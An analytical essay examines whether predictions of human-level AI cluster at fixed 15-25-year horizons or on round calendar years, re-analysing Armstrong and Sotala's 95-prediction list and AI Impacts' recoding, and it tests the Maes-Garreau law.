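# Round-number and fixed-horizon clustering in predictions of when human-level AI will arrive

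## What it means for predictions to cluster by year or by distance

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work people do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) starts the record of predictions about its arrival in 1950 with the mathematician Alan Turing. He estimated that by 2000 machines would pass as human 30% of the time in his conversational test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person. Later predictions vary widely, but people who discuss them often point to two patterns. Forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI is about twenty years away, whatever year they make the prediction, and they favor round calendar years such as 2030 and 2050. If these patterns are real, some of the dates may come from habit or a convenient starting number, which would make them weak evidence about AI.

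In 1959 the cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. A year later the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". Both quotations come from Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original context for the funder Open Philanthropy. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. More recently, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* put the forecaster Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work at 2045, which is 20 years away, the same distance Good gave more than six decades earlier.

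Hand-picked quotations can't prove that predictions cluster, and people who have looked at larger collections of predictions disagree about what they show. Open Philanthropy (2016) reproduced researcher Katja Grace's chart of published forecasts, noted a cluster around 2040 to 2050, and mentioned the common complaint that people are biased to predict AI twenty years ahead. Grace did not find the complaint very compelling. Armstrong and Sotala treated a version of it, with a range of 15 to 25 years, as a folk theorem that needed testing.

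### Dates, horizons and medians

The arrival date is the calendar year in which a forecaster expects human-level AI. The horizon is the number of years between the prediction and the arrival date. Read literally, Simon's prediction had an arrival date of 1980 and a horizon of 20 years. Fixed-horizon clustering means that predictions made in different years have similar horizons. Round-year clustering, which statisticians call heaping, means that arrival dates fall on years ending in 0 or 5 more often than a smooth spread of opinion would produce.

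A forecaster who thinks in probabilities has no single arrival date, so analysts usually work with a median date. For one person, this is the year by which arrival is as likely as not, and for a group, it is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by date. Most public statements do not give a median. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, points out that one person may "predict" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another gives the year when it seems almost certain. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* observes that people who say "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same as people who say "in about 100 years". An analyst who takes the midpoint of every range will nevertheless record the two statements fifty years apart.

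A prediction's horizon can depend on how an analyst reads it. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected the event "during the next thirty years". Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. An analyst who treats the thirty years as a point gets a horizon of 30 years, while one who treats them as a range starting in 1993 gets a midpoint 15 years away. The midpoint of the calendar bounds, rounded down as Armstrong and Sotala round, is 2017, which gives a horizon of 24 years. Vinge's prediction therefore counts as a case of "15 to 25 years" if the analyst records 15 or 24, but not 30.

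Anchoring means starting from a number already in mind and adjusting too little away from it. A person's forecast can differ depending on whether they are asked for a horizon or an arrival date, even though adding the horizon to the current date gives the arrival date. In *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, LeBoeuf and Shafir asked people for estimates either in units ("How many days until...") or as an end point ("On what date..."). When the length of the interval was uncertain, the estimates in units were consistently lower. They attribute this to people starting from today, adding units one after another and stopping too soon.

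*Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) reports anchoring experiments in which people adjusted too little from a starting number that they had come up with themselves and knew was wrong but close. Uncertain numbers from an outside source do not trigger this kind of adjustment. A forecaster's own stock figure of twenty years and a year printed in a survey question could therefore both influence an answer, but perhaps through different mechanisms.

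### Three patterns on one plot

A prediction made in year *t* with arrival date *A* has horizon *h* = *A* − *t*. We can plot each prediction with *t* on the horizontal axis and *h* on the vertical axis.

If everybody names the same horizon *h*, the points form a flat line when plotted against the year of prediction. If everybody names the same arrival date *A*, the line falls by one year per year and reaches zero in year *A*. Round-year clustering therefore produces several parallel falling lines, one for each favoured date, with few points between them. The lines for 2030, 2035 and 2040, for example, are spaced five years apart, with later dates higher.

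In an invented example, three people say "twenty years" in 1990, 2005 and 2020, and three others say "2040" in the same years.

| Year of prediction | "Twenty years": arrival date | "Twenty years": horizon | "2040": arrival date | "2040": horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2010 | 20 | 2040 | 50 |
| 2005 | 2025 | 20 | 2040 | 35 |
| 2020 | 2040 | 20 | 2040 | 20 |

If some forecasters always predict human-level AI in twenty years and others always predict it in 2040, the first group's predicted date moves from 2010 to 2040 between 1990 and 2020, while the second group's horizon shrinks from 50 years to 20. Both groups give the same answer in 2020, so that year's forecasts alone can't show whether forecasters are repeating a fixed horizon, a fixed date, or neither.

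Judging whether too many points sit on the round-year lines requires a benchmark. For ages, demographers use Whipple's index. *Quality of reported ages* defines it as the number of people aged 23 to 62 who report an age ending in 0 or 5, multiplied by five, divided by the total number of people in that age range, and multiplied by 100. A population with no preference for those digits scores 100, and one in which everybody rounds scores 500. In the 2020 US census, men scored 106.6 and women 105.3, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Age Heaping in the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC)* (2023). Both scores are close to 100, yet the bar for age 30 is still much higher than the bars next to it.

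The same arithmetic applies to predicted arrival dates. One calendar year in five ends in 0 or 5, so if opinion is spread smoothly, about a fifth of the dates should fall on those years. But a set of forecasts is far smaller than a census, which covers millions of people. Among sixty independent forecasts, chance alone could easily put anywhere from about six to eighteen on those years. The range is wider still if forecasters read one another, because their forecasts are then not independent.

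### When a round distance is also a round year

A prediction made in 2010 that human-level AI will arrive "in twenty years" gives both a round distance and a round year, 2030. The two coincide whenever a prediction is made in a year ending in 0 or 5 and the distance is a multiple of five years. Erdil's median is an example, since 2045 is a round year and was twenty years away at the time.

Census data contain the same ambiguity. In *Extremely higher number of observations for birth cohorts*, a data user named Sharon counted 367,886 records with the birth year 1960 in Indonesia's 2010 census, against 231,827 for 1959. In a 2010 census, a woman who rounds her age to 50 and a woman who rounds her birth year to 1960 can leave identical records. People also round lengths of time directly. According to *Point estimation of certain measures in organizational demography using variable-r methods*,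 US workers tend to over-report job tenures ending in 5 or 10 years. *A method of correction for heaping error in the variables* describes spells of unemployment that pile up at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months.

Predictions made in a year like 2012 can separate the habit of choosing round years from the habit of choosing round distances. In 2012, "twenty years" leads to 2032, while "2030" is eighteen years away. An analyst trying to tell the habits apart should start with such predictions and the forecaster's actual words. Even this fails if the forecaster rounds "about twenty years" to 2030 before speaking, or if whoever compiles the list does so afterwards. The second is plausible, since people who record answers also round them. *Effectiveness of modular approach in ensuring data quality in large-scale surveys*, on an Indian household survey of 2015–16, describes interviewers as well as respondents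 choosing numbers ending in 0 or 5 when they had to estimate an unknown age or year.

Grouping horizons into bands makes it harder to tell clustering by year from clustering by distance. Anyone who predicted 2030 between 2005 and 2014 had a horizon of 16 to 25 years. A collection drawn mostly from that decade would therefore show a thick band around twenty years even if nobody had a fixed distance in mind. Only predictions made further apart in time could show whether horizons shrink as the predicted year approaches.

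The two habits can also combine. Forecasters who want a date about twenty years away might round it to the nearest decade. From 1996 to 2005 they would predict 2020, and their horizon would fall from 24 years to 15. In 2006 they would switch to 2030, and the horizon would jump back to 24. Over half a century, the plotted horizons would form a sawtooth with an average of 19.5 years. A straight line fitted to all the points would be nearly flat, but a line fitted to any one of those ten-year stretches would fall by one year per year. Someone looking for a fixed horizon could find evidence of it in this plot, and so could someone looking for a preference for round years.

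### Different machines under one name

The plot only makes sense if the forecasters are predicting the same event, and in this record they often are not. Turing and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both made predictions about a conversational test, which Kurzweil expected a computer to pass by 2029. Simon was writing about work. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face, so it isn't clear that he had human-level AI in mind. In 1959 Good wrote about an artificial brain, but by 1965 he was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is superintelligence, a much higher bar. Vinge also predicted when an intelligence greater than human would arrive, although the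 abstract to his *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), another copy of the same talk, gives a date only for "the technological means" to create one.

Recent forecasts differ about as much. Erdil's forecast of 2045 is for the full automation of remote work. Forethought compares it with a January 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The gap comes partly from disagreement about the pace of progress, and perhaps partly from their describing different machines.

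Asking everyone the same question does not solve this problem. The writer Alexander Kruel asked researchers when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, but does not necessarily have the same behaviour or capability. Nils Nilsson substituted his own question of when AI would be able to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. AI Impacts, which quotes both answers, says that readers of a briefer survey would have misunderstood at least one of them.

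Armstrong and Sotala wanted dates for a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance". When a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, they used it uncorrected, reasoning that the database held few of either and in roughly equal numbers. This is a reasonable way to keep an overall average about right, but it is less reliable for comparing decades, because one kind of machine may have been the usual subject in 1960 and another in 2010. No single correction would work for every forecast, because forecasters differ on how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Vinge thought it would follow shortly, and on that view a date for superintelligence is nearly a date for human-level AI, while for someone who expects slow progress the two could be decades apart.

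So a flat line from 1960 to 2020 might mean that forecasters kept repeating a number, or that they kept raising the standard for human-level AI. Muehlhauser traces some of the early optimism to the idea that solving computer chess would be roughly equivalent to solving AI in general. A forecast that computer chess will be solved in twenty years has the same horizon as a forecast that a machine will be able to do any remote job in twenty years, but the two express very different beliefs about how fast the field is moving.

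### What a pattern could show

On a flat line, the predicted arrival date moves one year later with every year that passes. Forecasters who repeat a habit would produce a flat line, but so might forecasters who follow the evidence closely and find it disappointing year after year. Other possible causes are psychological effects, statistical effects, and the selection of which predictions get published and collected. A falling line doesn't prove good reasoning either, since three people who all say "2040" may have copied the date from one another.

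Round years are similarly ambiguous. A forecaster may have rounded an estimate to the nearest multiple of five, which moves the date by two years at most and hardly matters if the forecaster would admit to a margin of decades. The round year matters much more if the forecaster started from it and never moved far away.

AI Impacts treats a resemblance between old and new predictions as only weak evidence that the newer forecasters are ignoring what has happened in the meantime. How weak it is depends on what forecasters who followed the evidence would have predicted in the same years. A pattern in any set of predictions can show that evidence did not drive them only if forecasters who followed the evidence would have been unlikely to produce the same pattern.

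## Armstrong and Sotala's count of 95 predictions

The claim that human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away rests largely on one list. Luke Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned the researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, dating from 1950 to 2012. In August 2012 Armstrong described the list in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions*. He counted philosophical arguments as predictions too, such as the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. He could interpret only 95 of the 257 as giving a date for human-level AI.

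Very few of those 95 named a year by which the forecaster thought AI was as likely as not. Armstrong therefore reduced each entry to one "median" date, using these rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability attached, he took that year.
- For a survey or other collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's answer and entered it as one prediction.
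- For a date that concerned only partial AI or superintelligence, he took the date as it stood.

For ambiguous phrases such as "within thirty years", Armstrong read extracts from the source and made a judgement call. He says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he only chose a date the forecaster had given or the midpoint of a range. He published the list with and without his medians, and asked anyone producing their own to settle on criteria first. AI Impacts subsequently recoded an edited version of the list under different rules and got median dates that were a few years later.

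One of the 95 predictions is Armstrong's own, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by it.

### A third of the horizons in one ten-year band

Armstrong and Sotala calculated each prediction's horizon and compared two groups, 62 predictions by "experts" in relevant fields and 33 by "non-experts" such as journalists and writers. The labels are in quotation marks here because Armstrong and Sotala apparently read them off the wrong column of their spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains.

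Of the 62 "expert" predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 "non-expert" predictions. Armstrong and Sotala also graphed 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the "AI winter" of the eighties and nineties, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. That graph had much the same shape, although only predictions with fairly short horizons could have failed by 2012.

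Over a third of all 95 predictions in *AI timeline predictions* put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Without the 12 that put it more than 75 years ahead, the share is 40%, and 50% fall between 15 and 30 years. Beyond 30 years there are progressively fewer predictions, apart from a small rise at 50 years, which appears only among the "experts". This rise could also come from a habit, that of choosing round numbers, but with so few predictions it could easily be chance.

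Armstrong initially set out to check the stereotype that people put any new technology 20 to 30 years away. The histogram did not quite fit that range, and he remarked that 15 to 25 years would fit. The paper presents 15 to 25 years as the folk theorem to be tested. This is a problem because the same data suggested the range and then confirmed it, and almost any small collection of numbers will have some ten-year stretch that looks crowded.

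Armstrong and Sotala originally called the "expert" figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range. Later papers used stronger wording for the same 95 predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) described "a strong tendency", and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cited a "clear prevalence" of predictions 15 to 25 years out.

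Armstrong and Sotala also complain that expert predictions contradict one another, with gaps of fifty years common. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, Armstrong and colleagues give a standard deviation of 26 years. This is slightly at odds with the claim that experts all favor the same horizon. But some of the spread comes from pooling six decades of predictions, and differing dates are evidence of disagreement about AI only when the predictions were made at around the same time. If forecasters had spoken at an even rate from 1950 to 2012 and all said "twenty years", their arrival dates would have run from 1970 to 2032, with a standard deviation of about 18 years.

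The list also leaves out many early doubters. Armstrong notes that in the first decades of computing, people were very willing to say AI was impossible. Such a claim has no horizon, so it is missing from the 95. None of the listed predictions from before the 1990s is for more than fifty years ahead. By the 2000s, doubters more often said "in a century or two", which does give a horizon. A reader of the post also worried that people who think AI is near are more likely to find the subject worth discussing in public. The list may therefore reflect what people who publish dates tend to say, which isn't quite the same as what people in the field believed.

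### How surprising is 34%?

The 34% share is high only if it exceeds the share we would expect in the band if nobody favored it. Neither the paper nor the post gives an expected share, but it is easy to try some values.

Suppose that longer horizons are steadily less popular, with each extra year attracting the same fraction fewer predictions than the year before. This is an exponential curve. If its median is 25 years, the share of predictions more than *h* years away is 2^(−*h*/25). The share from 16 to 25 years is then

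2^(−15/25) − 2^(−25/25) = 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16.

| Group | Predictions | Expected at 16–25 years | Counted at 16–25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts" | 62 | 10 | 21 |
| "Non-experts" | 33 | 5 | 13 |
| All | 95 | 15 | 34 |

If the 62 "expert" predictions were independent draws from this curve, 21 or more would fall in the band about once in 2,400 tries. The curve fits reasonably well elsewhere. It implies that 12.5% of predictions should be more than 75 years ahead, and 12 of the 95 (12.6%) were. On this comparison, the crowding is very hard to attribute to chance.

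But the exponential curve is an odd model of sensible predictions. Under it, the most common prediction is that human-level AI will arrive next year, and nearly a quarter of predictions fall within a decade. For most of the period from 1950 to 2012, anyone who looked at the machines of the day had good reason to think that human-level AI was not about to arrive, and people who thought it was centuries off had little reason to publish a date. We should therefore expect predictions to peak somewhere between those extremes, even if every forecaster was thinking hard about the evidence.

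So suppose instead that the curve rises to a peak at 20 years and then falls, with the same median of 25. A log-normal curve, which is a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale, can have this shape. Its spread σ has to satisfy σ² = ln(25/20), which makes σ about 0.47. Writing Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the share of predictions in the band is

Φ(0) − Φ(ln(15/25)/0.47) = 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36.

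That is 22 of 62, almost exactly the 21 that Armstrong and Sotala counted. The curve fits distant predictions badly, since it implies that only about 1% should be for more than 75 years ahead. If we suppose instead that one forecaster in eight is a sceptic who gives a date beyond the band, and the rest follow the curve, then about 20 of the 62 should fall in the band, and the chance of 21 or more is about 40%.

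The same count is therefore either very unlikely or ordinary, depending on the comparison curve, and the list doesn't show which curve is right. The peaked curve shows that a peak at 20 years is compatible with forecasters who hold a range of honest views centred a couple of decades out, but it doesn't explain why opinion peaked there. If the peak stayed at 20 years decade after decade while the evidence changed, that would count against the forecasters.

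A histogram of horizons can't show whether forecasters shared arrival dates, because it leaves out the year in which each prediction was made. AI Impacts points out that most of the predictions in its edited version of the list were made within twenty years of one another, so similar horizons are not very surprising. One reader of *AI timeline predictions* took Armstrong's scatter plot, which does include the years, and drew falling diagonals across it to mark shared arrival dates. The reader saw early forecasters favoring a date around 2000, a large later group favoring the 2020s and 2030s, a smaller one favoring 2080 to 2110, and four people choosing 2200. On this reading, people were sharing dates, and the common horizon was partly a by-product. However, the reader identified the groups by eye in Microsoft Paint, and another reader warned that groups found in so few points are unlikely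 to hold up.

Two other problems weaken the significance test even on the exponential curve.

Armstrong chose the band after seeing the data. We can allow for this by supposing that he would have been equally struck by any of the 26 ten-year bands starting between 5 and 30 years out. The chance that at least one of them would produce a result as surprising as one in 2,400 is at most 26 in 2,400, or about 1%. The late choice of band therefore considerably weakens the evidence against the exponential curve but doesn't eliminate it.

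Repeat entries weaken the evidence for clustering more. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good all appear at least twice, according to AI Impacts. A person who gives the same date in two interviews adds two predictions to the count but only one independent opinion. If the 62 entries were worth only 30 independent ones, with 10 of them in the band, the share would still be about a third, but the chance of getting at least that many from the exponential curve would rise from one in 2,400 to about one in 70. After multiplying by 26 to account for all the possible bands, there would be little evidence of clustering left. The figure of 30 is invented, and the real one may well be higher. Unless the real figure is known, any precise significance level for this list is spurious.

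The sample is also too small to rule out a fairly large difference between the groups, though Armstrong and Sotala write that their two graphs are almost identical. The gap between 34% and 39% is about half its standard error, which is roughly ten percentage points. Even if the labels had been right, "experts" and "non-experts" could have differed by about fifteen points without the 95 predictions revealing it.

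### The Maes–Garreau law

Armstrong and Sotala also used the list to test another explanation for the predicted dates, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

The idea goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Kevin Kelly, in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), recounts that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Rodney Brooks, one of those colleagues, later described the talk in a book. Maes had collected as many public predictions of this kind of uploading as she could find and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. By Brooks's account, the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

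The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope among people he wrote about, and extended the idea to other technologies. Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, stated their hunches as a law. He defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and proposed that most favorable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date.

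Kelly's law is a much looser claim than Maes's. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in ten years fits Kelly's law, but is a counterexample to the idea that people predict AI for the end of their lives. Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI transforms everything, along with the forecasters' birthdates. Assuming that everyone lives to 100, half the predicted dates came before the forecaster's death. That is weak support even for the looser claim, because a forty-year-old who lives to 100 has sixty more years. If forecasters gave no thought to death and their horizons followed the exponential curve used above, about four in five forecasters of that age would still pick a date within their lifetime.

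Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place the future they can imagine before it. Under either explanation, the strict form of the law predicts a roughly fixed date rather than a fixed horizon. A forecaster's expected year of death stays about the same as they age, so their predicted date should too, and their horizon should shrink by a year every year. People born around the same time should predict about the same date.

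Sotala ran the first test on the MIRI list. He assumed that people live to 80, or to their current age if they are already older, and kept one prediction per person. *AI timeline predictions* reports that only 6 of the 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The median was two years after death, but the values ranged from 41 years before to 184 years after, and only 14 of the 37 were within ten years. In a broader count of 65 predictions, Sotala found 31 dated before the forecaster's expected death and 34 that were not, so Kelly's claim that most fall before it doesn't hold either.

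Armstrong and Sotala retained 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. Twelve of them (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and they concluded that the evidence does not support the law.

I would expect some predictions to land near a forecaster's death by accident, though, and the paper gives no estimate of how many.

A sixty-year-old who expects to live to 80 has twenty years left. If they choose a horizon the way everyone else on the list does, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will be 16 to 25 years, and so end close to their expected death. A thirty-year-old has fifty years left and will rarely choose a horizon close to that. The right comparison would shuffle the forecasters' ages at random among the predictions and count how many still fell near a forecaster's expected death. Without that comparison, the 22% figure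 rules out the idea that forecasters typically choose dates near the end of their lives, but not a weak tendency to do so.

A later test avoids the need to define "near". If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a forecaster's horizon would be 80 minus their age, and the correlation between age and horizon would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of −0.017 in its edited copy of the list. Older people expected AI slightly sooner, but age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in horizons. A few predictions centuries away can distort a correlation, and AI Impacts allows that some other effect could be masking the law.

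Maes may have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts notes that uploading, and perhaps the Singularity, could directly save a person from death, while human-level AI would not obviously do so. Wishful thinking about death could therefore shape predictions of uploading without affecting predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts treats the failure of the law as some evidence that wishful thinking in general doesn't strongly influence predicted AI dates. This evidence is limited because people can want AI soon for reasons unrelated to their age, such as money or curiosity.

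### From clustering to unreliable experts

After rejecting the Maes–Garreau law, Armstrong and Sotala were left with forecasters' preference for dates 15 to 25 years away. One common explanation is that such a date earns a forecaster attention without the risk of being proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala's main argument was that experts have no special skill at predicting when AI will arrive, a broader conclusion that doesn't depend on forecasters having that motive.

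Much of the argument comes from research on experts in other fields. Armstrong and colleagues credit the following list of conditions to the psychologist James Shanteau. They take its main lesson to be that the nature of the task matters more than anything about the expert.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge is static | it changes |
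| they decide about things | they decide about behavior |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree on it |
| the problem is more predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
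| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition that clearly favors AI forecasters, which is that people expect and tolerate errors. They put most weight on feedback. A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow and adjust, while someone who predicts AI in twenty years must wait twenty years and might learn from only two such predictions in a working life. Most of the forecasters on the list had received no feedback on their predictions.

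Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from putting work and money into a problem, and people can estimate it fairly well. Release dates for video games, for example, are often too optimistic but rarely absurd. Insight is progress that requires a new idea, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when a proof will be found. Many predictions on the list assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. The hardware trend behind such a forecast may be solid, but the forecasters were also judging that AI needs only enough hardware, and they often gave no argument for this.

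Armstrong and Sotala meant the 95 predictions to show that this theoretical worry was justified. The dates were widely scattered, the "experts" made predictions similar to everyone else's, and recent predictions resembled the ones that had failed. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong granted that modern experts might be right and AI might be close this time. But he thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that people with good information and no biases would arrive at exactly the same distribution as their biased predecessors.

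This step is the weakest part of the argument. Fifteen failed predictions are far too few to establish that two distributions are the same, and the predecessors' failure doesn't show that they were biased, because people can reason well from what they know and still miss by decades. In later work, Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers expected significant advances from one summer's work and were badly wrong. Yet Armstrong and colleagues judged that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, because it came from people who had built computers and had broken the problem into sensible parts.

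The argument about feedback still holds, because it doesn't depend on the predictions clustering. If forecasters can't learn from their mistakes, their dates should have wide margins of error, whether they fall at 20 years or are spread evenly over a century. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that any AI timeline should carry much greater uncertainty. They thought individual forecasters could do better by breaking the problem down, making checkable interim predictions, or deriving the date from an explicit model.

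Later writers have tended to repeat all of Armstrong and Sotala's findings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* repeats that predictors favor dates 15 to 25 years away, that the Maes–Garreau law fails, and that experts' predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts. It also advises caution about any particular forecast. That advice is reasonable, but the comparison between experts and non-experts used the wrong spreadsheet column.

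## The AI Impacts re-examination of the same predictions

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano of AI Impacts re-examined the predictions in the spreadsheet that Armstrong and Sotala had published. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, credits Grace and Christiano with much of the best recent work on AI forecasts. AI Impacts (2015) released their edited list in May 2015. It is shorter than the original and codes each statement differently. While working with the spreadsheet, Grace also found the mistake behind the claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions.

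### Thirty fewer predictions

AI Impacts cut the list from 95 predictions to 65, even after adding some that the original search had missed. It kept only one copy of any statement that appeared under two sources, and it counted predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart as a single prediction. It removed the results of large surveys, which Armstrong had entered as single predictions, because a survey's median answer and one person's public statement are different kinds of evidence. It also removed entries that weren't about general AI or that came from people who had collected them in a biased way.

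A biased way of collecting predictions can create a cluster by itself. Someone had apparently asked a group whether human-level AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The original list recorded only the "within 70 years" answers as predictions, so it contained several 70-year horizons, a number chosen by whoever wrote the question. AI Impacts points out in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that this method yields 70-year predictions almost regardless of what the group believes.

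The list treated a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in the same way. Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The list had an entry for Kurzweil but none for Kapor, because "not by 2029" doesn't give an arrival date.

With Armstrong's own dates, the median prediction was 2030 both before and after these deletions. The mean rose from 2040 to 2046, but a few very distant dates have a large effect on it. AI Impacts did not repeat the count of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead, but used other methods to examine whether horizons had stayed the same.

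### Two dates for each statement

Armstrong had reduced each statement to one date. AI Impacts instead recorded up to two:

- the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not, which it calls the "minimum probable year";
- the latest year at which the statement implies that human-level AI is still less likely than not, the "maximum improbable year".

Four statements made in 2010 show how much the method can matter.

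| Statement in 2010 | Midpoint, if read as a range | Earliest likely year | Latest unlikely year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will arrive within fifty years" | 2035 | 2060 | none |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | none | none | 2080 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | 2505 | 3000 | none |

The midpoint rule turns "within fifty years" into a horizon of 25 years, "within forty years" into 20 and "within thirty years" into 15. A coder who applied it mechanically to these three ordinary phrases would place all three predictions in the folk theorem's range of 15 to 25 years, although none of the speakers mentioned those numbers. The rule can also move predictions out of the range, since "within twenty years" becomes 10.

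It isn't clear how much of the original cluster arose this way, because Armstrong judged such phrases case by case, and he and Sotala don't report how often he treated one as a range.

In the recoded and edited list, the median of the earliest likely years is 2037 and the median of the latest unlikely years is 2033, compared with 2030 for Armstrong's dates. If most of the predictions near the middle had been ranges that Armstrong cut in half, undoing the halving would have doubled their horizons and probably moved the median by more than seven years. Halved ranges therefore probably account for a minority of the cluster, though medians alone can't rule out a larger effect.

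AI Impacts' method errs in the opposite direction, toward dates that are too late. If someone who thinks AI is likely by 2020 is asked whether it will exist in 2060, they will say yes. The method then records 2060 as their earliest likely year, forty years later than they actually think. AI Impacts therefore treats its curve of these years as an upper bound on people's real median dates.

### Predictions before and after 2000

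If forecasters always place human-level AI the same number of years ahead, that horizon should not depend on when they make the prediction. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, reports a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its horizon, measured to the earliest likely year. Later forecasters tended to give very slightly longer horizons, but the year of prediction accounts for less than 2% of the variation. If forecasters had agreed on a calendar year instead, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

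However, a correlation for this list is sensitive to outliers. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) mentions a 2012 prediction that AI would arrive in 3012. If the correlation includes that prediction, its thousand-year horizon probably accounts for most of the variation, and the figure of 0.13 is little guide to the other predictions.

Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem, because an extreme prediction counts no more than any other. AI Impacts split the list at 2000 and calculated what fraction of each group expected AI within any given number of years. The fractions never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

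AI Impacts gives a median earliest likely arrival year of 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. The median moved 18 years later, but the spread of horizons stayed about the same. This is the best support in the edited list for fixed-horizon clustering.

The comparison is still a weak test. The sizes of AI Impacts' occupational groups imply that about 18 predictions date from before 2000 and 41 from later. Two random samples of those sizes from the same pool would typically have a largest gap of more than 20 points, so the observed gap of 15 points is a close match. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the usual test for comparing distributions, would not detect a difference at the 5% level until the gap reached about 38 points. Forecasters could have changed their horizons considerably without this comparison showing it.

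The predictions are also unevenly spread over time. Muehlhauser notes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that the original search found only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. About half of the "before 2000" group must therefore come from the last few years of the 1990s. Comparing those predictions with ones made between 2000 and 2012 covers a period shorter than many of the predicted horizons. Over that period, a group that keeps saying "about thirty years" and a group that keeps saying "about 2035" differ by little more than a decade on average, which is hard to detect when individual predictions are scattered over a century.

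The longer comparison gives a different result. AI Impacts found six predictions from before 1980, and all six had horizons below the list's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with probability

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

This suggests that horizons lengthened after the first decades of AI, contrary to the idea that they have been constant since 1950.

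The calculation assumes six independent opinions, but they may not be independent. The early AI scientists knew each other, and the ten-year rule would allow two entries from the same person if they were far enough apart. The six may also not represent their field, since researchers who answered a survey published in 1973 were apparently less optimistic. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not indicate how quickly the writers expected progress towards human-level AI. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did comment on machines taking over, but wrote only that "this bridge is a long way in the future", without giving a date.

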